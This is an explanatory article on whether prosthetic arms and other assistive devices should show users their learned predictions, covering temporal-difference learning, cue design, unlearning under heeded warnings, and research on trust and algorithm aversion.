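# Showing or hiding a learning device's predictions: effects on trust, understanding and joint control

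## Assistive devices that predict, and what it means to show a prediction

A myoelectric prosthesis is a powered artificial limb that its user controls with electrical signals from their muscles. In some experimental arms, software also learns to predict what the user will do next or what the arm is about to touch, and it corrects those predictions during use. Researchers have built similar predictors into wheelchairs, robot arms and medical implants. Designers of these devices must decide how much of a prediction to show the user. The device can act on the prediction without showing it, or communicate it through a buzz, a sound, a light or a sentence. This choice may affect whether people come to trust and understand the device, and how well they complete tasks with it. Artificial arms are a good place to start because the person and the machine control the same limb.

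### Few muscles, many joints

Muscles produce a small voltage when they contract, and electrodes on the skin can record it as an electromyogram, or EMG. *Upper limb prostheses* (Fricano, Viva and colleagues, 2026), a review of hand, wrist and elbow devices, describes the usual arrangement, in which electrodes inside the socket of the prosthesis pick up signals from two opposed muscle groups and a microprocessor turns them into motor commands. The hand closes when the user contracts the wrist flexors and opens when they contract the wrist extensors. In proportional control, a stronger contraction gives a faster movement or a firmer grip.

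Two signals can provide much of the control needed by someone who has lost only the hand. An amputation above the elbow also removes the forearm muscles, typically leaving just the biceps and triceps as signal sources for controlling an elbow, a wrist and a hand. Surgeons can create more signal sites by rerouting nerves to other muscles. In *Dynamic Switching and Real-time Machine Learning for Improved Human Control*, Pilarski, Dawson and colleagues (2012) describe the general problem as a machine having more controllable dimensions than its user has control channels.

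The common workaround is switching control. The user drives one joint at a time and steps through a fixed list to reach another by tensing two muscles at once, pressing a button or pulling a cable. After a switch, the same biceps signal that bent the elbow may close the hand. Recent commercial arms offer more than twenty grips and joint motions, but clinicians often cut the list to a few because stepping through it takes so much time and thought, as Edwards, Hebert and Pilarski (2016) point out in *Machine Learning and Unlearning to Autonomously Switch*. Dawson, Parker and colleagues (2024) give the usual number as three joints or fewer in *Joint Action is a Framework for Understanding Partnerships*. Users lose their place in the list, and repeated switching tires them.

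Many people stop using their prosthetic arms. Fricano and colleagues cite average rejection rates for electric prostheses of 23% among adults and 35% among children. Awkward control is one reason, but users also complain of weight, discomfort, stigma and the lack of any feeling from the device.

Designers add learning to get more out of the same few signals. One method, pattern recognition, trains a classifier to tell intended movements apart by the overall shape of the muscle activity. The user demonstrates a contraction for each movement, which takes a minute or two, and the classifier then stays fixed until the next training session. According to Dawson and colleagues, it usually handles two or three joints and sometimes five or six. Sweat, fatigue, a shifted electrode or a change of arm posture can degrade its performance. *Regenerative peripheral nerve interfaces (RPNIs) and implanted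 electrodes improve online control* (2026) reports that many users find hands controlled this way too complex and training-intensive for everyday life.

Adaptive switching keeps the simple two-signal control but reorders the list of joints. For each joint, the software predicts how much the user will move it in the next moments, then puts the joint with the highest prediction at the top. Each prediction is a general value function, a learned estimate of the discounted future sum of a signal. Reaching the right joint in a fixed list of five can take four switches, but with a good prediction it takes one. Autonomous switching goes further and lets the arm make that one switch by itself.

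### One prediction, handled four ways

Someone using an arm of this kind might often reach for a cup by straightening the elbow, switching control to the hand and closing it. After a few repetitions, the prediction for the hand begins to rise while the elbow is still extending. This prediction is a number that the software computes many times a second from joint positions, speeds and other sensor readings. Saying that the arm "expects" its user to close the hand means only that this number has gone up. In a simplified example, the number runs from 0 to 1 and rises from 0.2 when the reach begins to 0.8 when the elbow is nearly straight.

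The designer can keep that number from the user, as a *hidden prediction*. The software moves the hand to the top of the list, or selects it, and the user finds out by contracting a muscle and watching which joint moves. A correct guess saves the user some effort. But if the arm switches to the hand while the user wants to straighten the elbow another few centimetres, contracting the triceps opens the hand instead.

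A *thresholded cue* would be a short buzz when the number passes, say, 0.5. The user then knows that the hand has become likely and can get ready or hold off. The buzz is the same whether the number has reached 0.51 or 0.95, and it doesn't show how the number rose beforehand. *Continually Learned Pavlovian Signalling Without Forgetting for Human-in-the-Loop Robotic Control* (Parker, Dawson and Pilarski, 2023) used this type of cue for a different prediction. The participant steered a robot arm while facing away from it and heard a sound when predicted contact with a wall passed a fixed level.

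Showing the *raw prediction* means giving the user a signal that rises and falls with it. Edwards and colleagues used a vibration on the forearm whose frequency rose in proportion to the prediction that the user was about to change joints. The user can feel the difference between a prediction that stays near 0.45 and one that rises quickly past it. Reading the signal takes attention and practice. Such predictions are often not probabilities, so the user has to learn from experience which frequencies usually come before a switch.

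The last option is an explanation in words, for instance a recorded voice saying, "Hand next, because you usually close it after reaching toward the table." Unlike a buzz, a sentence can give a reason. But the learning software stores only numerical weights, so the designer has to build something extra to turn them into reasons. Speech is also slow. In *Temporal-Difference Learning to Assist Human Decision Making*, Edwards, Kearney and colleagues (2013) trained an arm to predict its user's switches, and the prediction rose only a fraction of a second before the switch. The example sentence above would still be playing after the hand had closed. Words suit slower work, such as the toy-assembly task described in *Communicative capital* (Mathewson, Parker and colleagues, 2022), where a robot built a toy with a person and communicated its intention at each point through a speech synthesizer.

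The arm computes the same number in all four cases, so showing a prediction does not by itself make it more accurate. If the arm picks the right joint nine times out of ten, adding a vibration does not change that rate, but it gives the user a chance to notice when the arm is about to pick the wrong one. An experiment on disclosure should therefore hold the predictor fixed and vary only what the user perceives. This is hard when the device keeps learning, because a user who acts on a cue changes the data the device learns from. In the wall task, people who acted on the warnings stopped hitting the walls, and some versions of the software then unlearned where the walls were.

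Showing a prediction also differs from restoring sensation. Most commercial prostheses give their users no sense of touch or position, so people have to watch the hand to know what it is doing. Attempts to solve this problem mostly use reactive feedback, which relays what sensors measure now, such as contact, grip force or joint angle. Predictive feedback relays a forecast of what they will soon measure. The two are easy to confuse because the same vibration motor can deliver either, but a buzz at the moment of impact comes too late to prevent the impact. Adam Parker and colleagues compared them in *Using Learned Predictions as Feedback to Improve Control and Communication* (2014), giving people either the momentary electrical load on a robot limb's motors or a learned forecast of that load. The forecast led to fewer impacts, though they called the results preliminary.

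The cup example is even further from sensation. No nerve in a biological arm carries information about which joint the user is about to control, because a biological arm has no list of joints to switch between. Parker and colleagues (2023) suggest thinking of feedback without a biological counterpart as closer to signalling.

### The arm as a partner

Signalling takes two parties, and several of these researchers describe the prosthesis as a second party. They borrow the idea of joint action from psychology, where it means two or more agents coordinating in space and time to bring about a shared result. *Joint Action* (Vesper, Abramova and colleagues, 2017) uses the stock example of two people carrying a sofa. Each has some representation of where the sofa should end up, monitors how the carrying is going, and predicts which way the other will turn. The partners can also make further adjustments,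 called coordination smoothers, that make it easier to coordinate. For example, whoever is nearer the door opens it while the other briefly takes more of the weight.

Dawson, Parker and colleagues ask how far three kinds of arm controller show these four hallmarks. The table gives part of their assessment of the machine's side, from the 2022 version of their paper.

| Does the controller… | Fixed-list switching | Pattern recognition | Adaptive switching |
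|---|---|---|---|
| represent the shared goal? | no | possibly | possibly |
| monitor the user's actions? | yes | yes | yes |
| predict the user's actions? | no | yes | yes |
| predict its own actions? | no | no | no |
| make its actions more predictable? | no | yes | yes |
| send coordination signals? | yes | yes | yes |
| keep adapting its predictions in use? | no | no | yes |

On this reading, an arm with a fixed list is an ordinary tool. The two learning controllers may count as partners, depending on how much of the goal their software can represent. A load sensor in the gripper might help a controller infer that there is an object to grasp, but folding a towel is beyond it. The researchers reached these judgements by discussion, drawing on medicine, neuroscience, computing and engineering, and ran no experiment to test them.

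Dawson and colleagues also credit the human with representation, monitoring and prediction under every controller, since studies show that prosthesis users form an internal model of their device, a learned prediction of how it will respond to a command. That seems generous when the device hides its own predictions about the user. The user can still represent the goal, because they know it is the cup. They can monitor the device only in part, because they see the joints move but not the list reorder. Their ability to predict is reduced most. A user can memorise a fixed list and know exactly what the next switch will bring, but has much less to memorise when the order depends on a hidden forecast. Dawson and colleagues themselves acknowledge that adaptive switching is inherently less predictable than a stable order.

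The adaptive controller then has to make up the loss through coordination smoothing. It freezes its list of joints from the moment the user starts switching until the chosen joint moves, and it signals which joint has come up. On commercial arms with a fixed list, users mostly need switching signals during training and then turn them off, but Dawson and colleagues treat such a signal as the minimum for good performance under adaptive switching. Learning therefore saves the user some switches but creates a need for disclosure that the fixed-list arm did not have.

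How much of its prediction a device needs to show is a separate question, because partners can sometimes coordinate without perceiving each other. Vesper and colleagues describe an experiment in which pairs of people had to jump forward and land at the same moment, unable to see or hear one another. Knowing how far their partner had to jump was enough for them to coordinate. By analogy, a wearer who has learned when the arm's prediction tends to rise might manage without the vibration, though a newcomer might still need it.

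Mathewson and colleagues call what such a pair builds up *communicative capital*, a resource that accumulates through interaction, is stored in both partners' memories, and eventually lets them do more together than either could alone. They compare the pair to a guide dog and its owner. The dog must be able to refuse a command when it perceives danger, and the owner has to learn both the commands and what to expect in response. In a prosthetic arm, the capital consists of the software's predictions about the user and the user's knowledge of the software. In an earlier statement of the idea, *Communicative Capital for Prosthetic Agents* (2017), Pilarski, Sutton and colleagues count even the motor noises that users of ordinary prosthetic arms learn to interpret. Building this capital takes effort, and Mathewson and colleagues warn that a more autonomous device can add to its user's mental load.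 They offer the idea as a hypothesis and call for controlled experiments that vary the machine's contribution.

### Trust, reliance, understanding and performance

Such experiments can measure several things that are easily confused. *Trust* is the user's expectation that the device will help when the outcome is uncertain and matters to them. *Reliance* is the user's behaviour: whether they accept or reverse the arm's choice of joint, and whether they watch the hand or look away. *Understanding* is the quality of the user's internal model of the arm. A user who understands the arm can tell, before contracting the biceps, which joint will move. *Task performance* is what person and arm achieve together, measured in cups lifted, switches made or seconds taken.

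Trust, reliance and understanding often rise together. Mathewson and colleagues report that people who used adaptive and autonomous switching expressed more trust as they grew familiar with the task and the learning software. Where the software's predictions were almost always right, people's behaviour also suggested that they needed to monitor the arm less. But someone may rely on an arm they distrust because reversing its choices is tiring. And someone who understands that the arm makes mistakes whenever they reach for the tap should trust it less at the sink. Showing the predictions would then have helped that person, even though their score on a trust questionnaire would fall.

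In WBHM's *Amputees often feel disconnected from their bionic hands*, Jacob George, who directs the Utah NeuroRobotics Lab, says that engineers can make a robotic hand that does tasks better than its user, but that people who receive one dislike it because it feels foreign and out of their control. This is an experienced researcher's observation, and he gives no measurement to support it. His laboratory responded with shared control, in which user and machine both contribute to the movement. Four people missing a hand tried it. With the machine's help they could reliably pick up a cup and mime a drink, and without it they crushed or dropped the cup every time. They also found the tasks less mentally demanding with help, according to the summary in Nature Asia (2025). The researchers varied the machine's share of the control, so the improvement in grasping doesn't show whether seeing the machine's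 predictions would have made anyone trust it more.

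## How a device learns a prediction and turns it into a signal

The number that rises while the elbow straightens is a general value function. The same mathematics can be used to predict a change of joint, the load on a motor or a collision. A collision is the easiest example to follow. Suppose a robot arm is moving toward a wall and its software runs in steps, twenty per second. A sensor reading, C, is 1 on any step when the arm touches the wall and 0 on every other step.

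### A discounted sum

The prediction for a situation s is

v(s) = E[ C(t+1) + γC(t+2) + γ²C(t+3) + … | S(t) = s ]

The present step is t, and S(t) is the arm's situation at that step, which the software describes with measurements such as the joint's position and speed. C(t+1) is the sensor reading one step from now, C(t+2) is the reading after that, and so on. The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later readings count for less. Each term of the sum has the form γᵏC(t+k+1), with k counting up from zero. E means the expected value, the average over everything that might follow, and the vertical bar means "given that".

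What happens next depends on how the user drives the arm. Butcher, Brenneis and colleagues (2022), in *Pavlovian Signalling with General Value Functions in Agent-Agent Temporal Decision Making*, therefore define a prediction by the signal to add up, the discount factor, and the policy, which is the rule that selects the actions. On an assistive device, the policy is usually whatever the user does. The same position near the wall should get a higher prediction with a careless driver than with a careful one.

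The discount factor γ sets how far ahead the prediction reaches, roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps. With γ = 0.9, that is ten steps, or half a second at this speed. The robot arm's predictions in *Using Learned Predictions as Feedback to Improve Control and Communication* used γ = 0.92 and reached about 0.6 seconds ahead. Other uses need much longer horizons. For example, *General Value Functions for Remaining Useful Life and Failure-Mode Prediction* (2026) applies the same kind of prediction to how long equipment will last and how it will fail.

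### Correcting the prediction after every step

The software could wait to see how the future turned out and then correct its prediction, but temporal-difference learning gets a correction after a single step. The sum that starts now equals the next reading plus γ times the sum that starts one step later. The software doesn't know that later sum, but it already has a prediction of it, and it uses this prediction as a stand-in:

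error = C(t+1) + γ × (next prediction) − (current prediction)

The device then corrects its current prediction by a fraction α of the error. A typical value of α, the learning rate, is 0.1.

Suppose the prediction at the arm's current position is 0.20. The arm moves one step closer to a wall without touching anything and reaches a position where the prediction is 0.50. With γ = 0.9, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 0.50 − 0.20 = 0.25, so the first position's prediction rises by 0.025 to 0.225. On the next step, the arm hits the wall and bounces back into a situation where the prediction is 0. The error is now 1 + 0 − 0.50 = 0.50, so the second position's prediction rises from 0.50 to 0.55, without anyone having told the software where the wall was.

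The software stores a weight for each of many features, such as "the shoulder is in position 12 and moving left", and adds up the weights of the features that currently apply. The 2014 arm divided its shoulder's range into 32 positions and had three features for each position (moving left, moving right and standing still), for a total of 96.

Learning one step at a time is slow because each approach to the wall extends the prediction back by only one position. If every prediction starts at zero, the first collision raises only the prediction for the position right next to the wall, to 0.1. On the second approach, the prediction for the position before it rises to just 0.009. Eligibility traces speed this up. The software keeps a fading record of the situations it has just passed through, and each error corrects the predictions for all of them, the most recent ones most. A setting λ (lambda)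 controls how slowly the record fades. With λ and γ both at 0.9, the first collision raises the predictions for the last three positions by 0.1, 0.081 and 0.066, starting with the one nearest the wall. With λ = 0, only the prediction for the latest position changes.

All this takes little computing power. Modayil, White and Sutton (2011), in *Multi-timescale Nexting in a Reinforcement Learning Robot*, had a wheeled robot circle a pen for over three hours while a laptop learned 2,160 predictions about its sensors and other inputs, with horizons from 0.1 to 8 seconds. Updating all of them took 55 milliseconds out of every 100. The prediction for one light sensor came to rise before the robot reached a lamp and to fall before the robot had passed it. Most of the learning happened in the first half hour. When the robot once stopped beside the lamp to let its motors cool, the light prediction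 got worse for a while, because a device that learns all the time also learns from unusual episodes.

### From a number to a cue

To warn the user about the wall, the designer can have the device buzz when the prediction reaches 0.5. If the arm is certain to touch the wall for exactly one step, n steps from now, every term in the sum is zero except one, and the prediction is γⁿ⁻¹. With γ = 0.9, the prediction is 0.48 eight steps before contact and 0.53 seven steps before, so the device buzzes seven steps (0.35 seconds) ahead. With γ = 0.99, it buzzes 69 steps (3.45 seconds) ahead, which is long enough for the user to finish a different movement and be unsure what the buzz was for.

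These figures assume that contact is certain. When it is only possible, a lower probability also lowers the prediction. With γ = 0.9, a prediction of 0.53 can therefore mean certain contact seven steps away or a 53% chance of contact at the next step. The arm needs to slow down soon in the first case and stop at once in the second. If the chance of a single contact is 40%, the prediction never rises above 0.4, so the device gives no signal even when the arm is one step from the wall. Lowering the threshold to 0.25 would produce a signal in this case and lengthen the warning of a certain contact to 14 steps, or 0.7 seconds, but it would also produce more false alarms.

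A thresholded cue hides how far the prediction is past the threshold and whether it is still rising. A continuous display shows both but leaves the user to tell certain contact from possible contact, and the trend is little help. The prediction grows by about 11% per step on a steady approach to a spot where contact is certain, and at exactly the same rate where contact has a 53% chance. The user can tell the two cases apart only after one of them has ended.

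A second prediction, with γ = 0.99 instead of 0.9, can separate the two cases. Certain contact seven steps away then gives 0.94, while the 53% chance of contact at the next step still gives 0.53. Modayil's robot learned each of its signals at four horizons, so a device could easily compute both predictions. But the user would have to feel and compare two signals within a third of a second, so it would make more sense for the software to compare them and show the result.

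The device can also predict the time directly. In what Butcher and colleagues call a countdown question, the signal to add up is 1 on every step until the event arrives. The prediction is then the expected number of steps left, and a threshold of 3 means "three steps to go". This is easier to read, but it hides the probability. An event that is equally likely to come in one step or in five also gives a prediction of 3. If the event might never come, the expected wait is infinite.

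The two kinds of prediction also behave differently before any learning has taken place. *The Frost Hollow Experiments* (Pilarski, Butcher and colleagues, 2022) compared them in a simulated game in which a cold wind blows at intervals and the player has to reach shelter first. All predictions started at zero. For the discounted sum, zero means that no wind is coming, and it took about 200 steps before the cues came consistently. For the countdown, zero means that the wind is here, so the cue was on from the start and didn't switch off until about 100 steps had passed. On a new prosthesis, the discounted sum would fail to warn the user, while the countdown would buzz so constantly that the user would learn to ignore it.

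Cues based on learned predictions are less likely to go off by mistake than cues based on raw sensor readings. The load on a motor fluctuates as the arm moves, and these fluctuations would trigger a sensitive threshold set on the load itself. A learned prediction is an average over many visits to the same position, so most of this noise cancels out.

### Fixed rules and learned rules

Butcher and colleagues call this way of communicating *Pavlovian signalling*. The device learns the prediction, but a fixed rule turns it into a signal. The name refers to Pavlov's dogs, which learned when food was coming but did not have to learn to salivate. The rule can be a threshold, or it can vary the frequency of a vibration with the prediction, as long as the designer sets the relation between them in advance.

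The designer therefore has to know how much warning the user needs. In *Assessing Human Interaction in Virtual Reality With Continually Learning Prediction Agents*, Brenneis, Butcher and colleagues (2021) put a person into the wind game and tuned the threshold by trial and error to give the person enough time to walk out of danger, which took 0.89 seconds. In return, the cue keeps the same meaning while the prediction behind it improves, so the user has only one thing to learn.

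Learning to use a cue can take much longer than learning to make one. In the version of the wind game without people, one program predicted the wind and sent a one-bit cue to a second program, which learned by trial and error how to move. The second program scored nothing without the cue, but with it came close to the score it reached with perfect foresight. The predictions were good after fewer than 500 steps, but the second program needed around 600 rounds of 1,000 steps to make full use of them. A person who has been told what a buzz means starts far ahead of such a program, so these figures are a poor guide to how long people would take.

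Pilarski and colleagues also tried richer signals, with three or five levels instead of the single bit. The receiving program tended to learn more slowly and end up with a higher score, though they describe this evidence as anecdotal. In an easier version of the game, where the best strategy was to stay put and ignore the wind, even perfect warnings lowered the score, probably because the program first had to learn to disregard them.

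Instead of following a fixed rule, a device can learn when to signal a prediction. Pilarski, Butcher and colleagues (2019) tested both approaches in *Learned human-agent decision-making, communication and joint action in a virtual reality environment*, with a player who collected fruit that gained or lost value as it ripened. Software predicted each fruit's value from its colour, which the player could not see in the dark. Under the fixed rule, the software played a sound whenever the predicted value was positive. Under the learned rule, it became more likely to play a sound at a given predicted value if the player then gained points, and less likely if the player lost them. The player collected more fruit in the dark with either rule, but made many mistakes while learning to interpret the sounds.

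The researchers thought that adding cues gradually, as the learned rule did, was probably better than the fixed rule. Their evidence is thin because the only player was one of the researchers, who always used the fixed rule first and the learned rule second, so practice could explain a difference. They also noticed that if the player reacts slowly and picks the fruit after its peak, the learned rule makes the software less likely to give a cue that was correct.

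*Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) makes a better case for learning when to alert people. In this user study, people could step in to help a partly autonomous robot explore an area. The researchers compared a learned alert policy with a threshold rule and with no alerts. The learned policy led to more explored area and a lower workload than either alternative. Trust did not differ significantly between the three, and neither did people's ratings of the alerts' usefulness.

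A policy for when to speak should also account for the time speaking takes. According to *Timing the Message* (2025), even methods that plan when to give messages tend to treat them as instantaneous, although giving a message can delay an urgent response.

### Learning without forgetting

When a cue helps the user avoid contact, the device can unlearn the prediction that triggers the cue. Suppose the prediction just before the wall is 0.8 and the user turns back when the device buzzes. The arm makes no contact, and the prediction for moving away from the wall is 0. The error is therefore −0.8, and the prediction just before the wall drops to 0.72. After five such turns it is 0.47, and the device no longer buzzes at that position.

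The device correctly predicts what will happen given how the user drives, and a user who heeds the warnings has become unlikely to hit the wall. But the user drives that way only because of the warnings. The first contact-warning trials avoided the problem by switching learning off after a training period, which also stopped the device from adapting further.

Parker and colleagues studied this problem in their 2023 wall task, with the learning on throughout. They replaced the hand of a robot arm with a rod wrapped in conductive tape and lined a square wooden workspace with the same tape, so the software could register every touch. In each trial the arm swung back and forth fifty times, and the aim was to reverse it before it touched the sides. A program drove the arm in five trials for each learning method, backing off and reversing at every cue. One person then drove it in three trials for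 each method they tested.

With ordinary temporal-difference learning, the program's turning points moved outward one position at a time as the predictions faded, until the rod hit the wall. The collision restored the prediction, and the turning points began to move outward again. Eligibility traces made this much less frequent but didn't stop it.

The researchers had expected off-policy learning to solve the problem. An off-policy method learns what would happen under a different policy from the one in use, in this case one that keeps the arm moving in the same direction. Turning back should then not count as evidence that there is no wall. They gave each direction its own prediction, which learned only while the arm was moving that way. This method found the walls quickly, but the arm then hit them more often than it did with ordinary learning with traces. The researchers attribute this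 to each prediction receiving less data, with looseness in the motors, inertia and small timing errors also contributing.

A simpler change, which they call look-ahead, did help. The software still learns at the arm's current position, but it bases the cue on its prediction for a position a fixed number of places ahead. The user turns back before the arm reaches that position, so a successful turn doesn't change the prediction there.

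| Driver | Look-ahead | Contacts after the walls were first learned |
|---|---|---|
| Program | none | occasional, throughout the trials |
| Program | 1 position | occasional |
| Program | 2 positions | none |
| Person | none | repeated |
| Person | 2 positions | fewer, but still repeated |
| Person | 4 positions | one, late in one of three trials |

The person needed more look-ahead than the program because people take time to react and the warning sound started late. The results come from one participant, so other people may need a different amount of look-ahead. But they show that a setting that protects the prediction with a perfectly obedient driver can fail with a human driver.

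Look-ahead has several drawbacks. The designer has to choose the distance by hand, and the best distance will probably differ between users and between kinds of cue. Four positions are an eighth of the joint's allowed range, so someone who needs to work close to the wall may get the warning well before they want it. The protection also wears off if the arm keeps slipping a little past the usual turning point, because the software then starts to unlearn the positions it relies on. If someone moves the wall further away, the device will keep warning about the wall's old position until the user ignores the cue and drives the arm past it.

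Look-ahead also creates a problem for showing the raw prediction. The predictions fade at the positions the arm visits and stay high at the ones it avoids, so a gradual rise becomes a spike. A thresholded cue works just as well with a spike, but a user following a continuous vibration would lose the build-up that the vibration was meant to convey.

Parker and colleagues suggest replacing the fixed distance with a second set of predictions about where the arm will be, which the software would use to look up the danger there. They have not built this. *Permanent and Transient Representations for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead splits each prediction into a lasting part and a part that adapts quickly. In simulated chains and grids, this kept earlier knowledge available when an old task came back. A wall that the user always avoids is harder, because the old experience never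 comes back and even the lasting part might slowly fade.

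## Why people distrust a learning device they cannot see into

Suppose a prosthetic arm uses predictions to reorder its list of joints, and it moves the wrong one. The user sees the movement but not the prediction behind it. Hiding the prediction could cause distrust for at least four reasons. The user can't tell whether they or the arm made the mistake. The arm keeps learning, so what they knew about it last week may no longer be true. An unexpected movement can feel like losing control of their own limb. And a user who can't see how the arm selects a joint has to judge it mainly by its past results. The evidence for these causes is uneven, and people may instead distrust such devices simply because they fail too often, however much their designers disclose.

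### What trust rests on

In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See (2004) sort the information that supports trust into three kinds. *Performance* is what the machine does and has done, including how reliably it achieves the user's goals. *Process* is how it works and whether its methods suit the situation. *Purpose* is why its designers built it. For the arm that helps its user pick up a cup, performance might be a record of choosing the right joint nine times out of ten. The process is the learned prediction behind each choice, and the purpose is to save the user some switching between joints.

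Trust tends to be stable when it rests on several kinds of information, but it can collapse quickly when it rests on only one. Most of the evidence for this comes from research on trust between people. If it also holds for machines, hiding a device's predictions makes trust fragile because the user has almost no information about how the device works.

Most users know what their arm is for, so they can base their trust on more than its performance. Lee and See describe an experiment in which operators trusted an automatic controller before they had seen much of its work, because they had read a description of its purpose. But knowing the purpose doesn't help a user guess when the arm will choose wrongly.

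People also use whatever cues they can find to tell how a machine is working. Lee and See quote a boiler operator, from a study of computerised workplaces, who used to judge the boiler by its sounds and the colour of the fire, and felt uneasy without these cues in the new control room. Prosthesis users watch the hand, listen to its motors and feel vibrations through the socket. These cues reveal what the arm is doing now, but not predictions that haven't yet led to a movement.

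Users also can't safely test predictions they can't see. People can compare a machine's advice with what happens without following it, but they can judge a machine that acts for them only by letting it act. Lee and See suggest this is one reason trust often doesn't fully recover after an automatic controller improves, because operators who distrust it take over by hand and no longer see how well it would have done. Someone who turns off autonomous switching after a bad first day would be in the same position. If the arm kept signalling its predictions while the user switched joints by hand, the user could see them improve without risking a dropped cup.

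Such a signal should help users trust the arm only as much as its abilities warrant, and less where it often errs. A user who knows only the overall success rate has to trust every switch equally.

### Telling the arm's errors from one's own

Suppose the arm selects the wrong joint on 10% of attempts, and the user's muscle signal independently fails on 10%. About 19% of attempts then go wrong. A user who can't tell the two causes apart might blame the arm for every failure and think it nearly twice as unreliable as it is, or take all the blame and think the arm never errs. If the arm showed which joint it had selected before moving, the user could correctly identify the cause of many of these failures.

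Prosthesis users describe this kind of uncertainty. *Experience of adults with upper-limb difference and their views on sensory feedback* (Jabban, Metcalfe and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 37 adults and interviewed 15 of them. Trust was one of the main themes. People repeatedly said they could not be sure the prosthesis was doing what they expected, and some worried about holding a baby or shaking hands. The most common error they reported was dropping or crushing an object they were trying to hold. The paper gives the figure as 37.5% of survey participants, but no whole number out of 37 gives that percentage, so it probably refers to a smaller group who answered the question.

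One interviewee described always having to second-guess a prosthesis that works perhaps 90 or 95% of the time. Interviewees linked this uncertainty, especially with myoelectric control, to a feeling of having no control, and they compensated by watching the hand. They often said they would rather have reliability than more functions. The interviews show that unpredictable failures damage trust, but not how much of the damage comes from users being unable to tell whether they or the device caused a failure.

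*Neuromusculoskeletal Arm Prostheses* (Middleton and Ortiz-Catalan, 2020) reports interviews with three Swedish men who had lost an arm above the elbow. All three had used electrodes on the skin before surgeons attached their prosthesis to the bone and implanted electrodes in their muscles and nerves. With the skin electrodes, electrical interference could open the hand or move the elbow. One man dropped things when he walked past a source of interference such as a stove. All three said it had felt as if something in their surroundings was controlling the arm.

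The implanted electrodes removed most of this interference. One of the men had previously accepted stray movements as a limitation of the electrodes, but now he took them as a sign of a fault in the hand or its software and asked the engineers to fix it. Nobody had shown him anything new about how the controller worked, but with fewer possible causes left, he could tell more easily where an error came from.

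However, people might give an arm more than its share of the blame even if it showed its errors clearly. Lee and See cite an experiment in which people had more confidence in themselves than in an automatic system, even though its performance was based on their own behaviour and was exactly as good.

### Knowledge that goes out of date

In the survey by Jabban and colleagues, users of ordinary prostheses recalled that the mental effort of using them had dropped with practice, by an average of 1.38 points on a scale from 0 to 5. Part of what they had learned was presumably an internal model of the device. When a learning arm improves its predictions, it can make some of that knowledge obsolete.

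None of these interviews or surveys tested this with a learning prosthesis. The nearest evidence comes from simulated industrial plants, where operators supervised automatic controllers that sometimes went wrong. Lee and See report that a small fault with unpredictable results reduced trust more than a large fault that always produced the same error. People can work around a constant error, and they will rely on a faulty machine if they know about the fault in advance. Similarly, a prosthetic hand that always closes a little too far may be easier to trust than one whose errors change from day to day, although the analogy is loose because a learning arm should change mostly for the better.

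Trust can lag behind a device's improvement. In one model that Lee and See describe, a fault affects trust most at first, and the effect then fades exponentially. The model accounted for 60 to 86% of the variation in how much operators relied on the automation. When a system started out unreliable and got better, people continued to trust it less and use it less. This is a problem for a device that learns from scratch, because it performs worst on the day its user first puts it on. As the device improves, the user's outdated knowledge makes them too cautious.

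### Watching a machine err and improve

Two sets of forecasting experiments tested how seeing a machine's track record affects people. The machines only gave advice and did not control any movement, but the studies were much larger than any involving prostheses.

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies. In the first, 361 people used application data to predict how well business students would do. The researchers randomly assigned them to see 15 rounds of results from a statistical model, from their own forecasts, from both, or from neither. Participants then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine their pay for ten more predictions. The model was the better choice, since people's forecasts had 15 to 29% more error than the model's in the three studies that used this task.

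People who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it. On a five-point scale, confidence in its forecasts averaged 3.04 among those who had seen no results and 2.49 among those who had seen only the model's. Seeing their own mistakes did not significantly lower people's confidence in themselves. People who had seen the model's results were also less likely to choose it in a task about airline passengers, where human error was nearly twice the model's. Across the five studies, 83% of those who saw both their own results and the model's saw the model do better, yet this group was among the least likely to bet on it.

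The people who had not seen the model's results trusted it most, which is evidence against any simple theory that concealment causes distrust. But the experiments hid results, while a prosthesis that hides its predictions hides part of its process. Everyone in the student task knew that the model used data from hundreds of past students, but nobody saw how it reached a particular forecast. Trust based mainly on performance fell when people saw errors, as Lee and See would expect. No group saw the process as well as the results, so the experiments can't show whether seeing the process would have protected trust.

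In *Watch Me Improve*, Berger, Adam and colleagues (2020) tested whether people are more forgiving of a machine when they can see it improve. Their 452 online participants played a manager estimating the number of calls to a call centre. After eight training rounds, they made a ninth estimate that affected their pay, helped by an adviser described as either an industry expert or prediction software. Some participants met the adviser only in the last round. The others saw its estimates and the correct answers throughout training. For half of this second group, the adviser's error stayed around 5.5%, and for the other half it fell from 12% to 4.5%.

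In the final round, participants made an estimate, saw the advice and could then revise their answer. The researchers measured how far people moved toward the advice. Someone who first guessed 5,000 calls, saw advice of 6,000 and changed their answer to 5,600 gave the advice a weight of 60%. The average weights were as follows.

| Adviser | Not seen during training | Seen, not improving | Seen, improving |
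|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 74.6% | 39.9% | 63.6% |
| Human expert | 58.0% | 64.2% | 54.9% |

Seeing the software err without improving cut its influence almost in half, and seeing it improve restored most of that influence. The improving software had a higher average error, 6.3% against 5.5%. Both versions had an error of 4.5% in the last training round, so the difference in influence seems to come from the trend. The researchers had scripted the estimates, so no software was learning, but participants in a pretest perceived the improving version as having learned more.

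So a machine that changes can keep people's trust if they can see it improving. This only partly addresses prosthesis users' worry that their knowledge of the arm will become outdated. Participants had to judge whether the advice was good, but they didn't have to coordinate a movement with it or remember which joint would come next. An arm that makes fewer errors can still surprise its user by no longer making the old ones. The experiment also showed the correct answer beside every estimate, whereas an arm's user has to notice the improvement in daily life. A simple record of how often the arm chose correctly this week and last week might help.

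### Keeping the last word

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly. *Creative Drive and Algorithm Aversion* replicated this and found that letting people change the algorithm's results by a few per cent significantly reduced their aversion, while letting them influence its inputs had only a limited effect. People seem to care more about being able to correct a result than about helping to produce it. On a prosthesis, a quick way to cancel a switch might therefore increase trust more than letting the user choose which sensors the software learns from.

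Telling users about a switch is different from letting them control it. An arm could announce a switch that its user can't stop, or switch silently and let the user reverse it afterwards. But users need notice to prevent an unwanted movement, so a cue that comes early enough can let them refuse a switch instead of having to undo it. Neither forecasting study tested whether notice alone, without the ability to change anything, makes people more willing to accept what a machine does.

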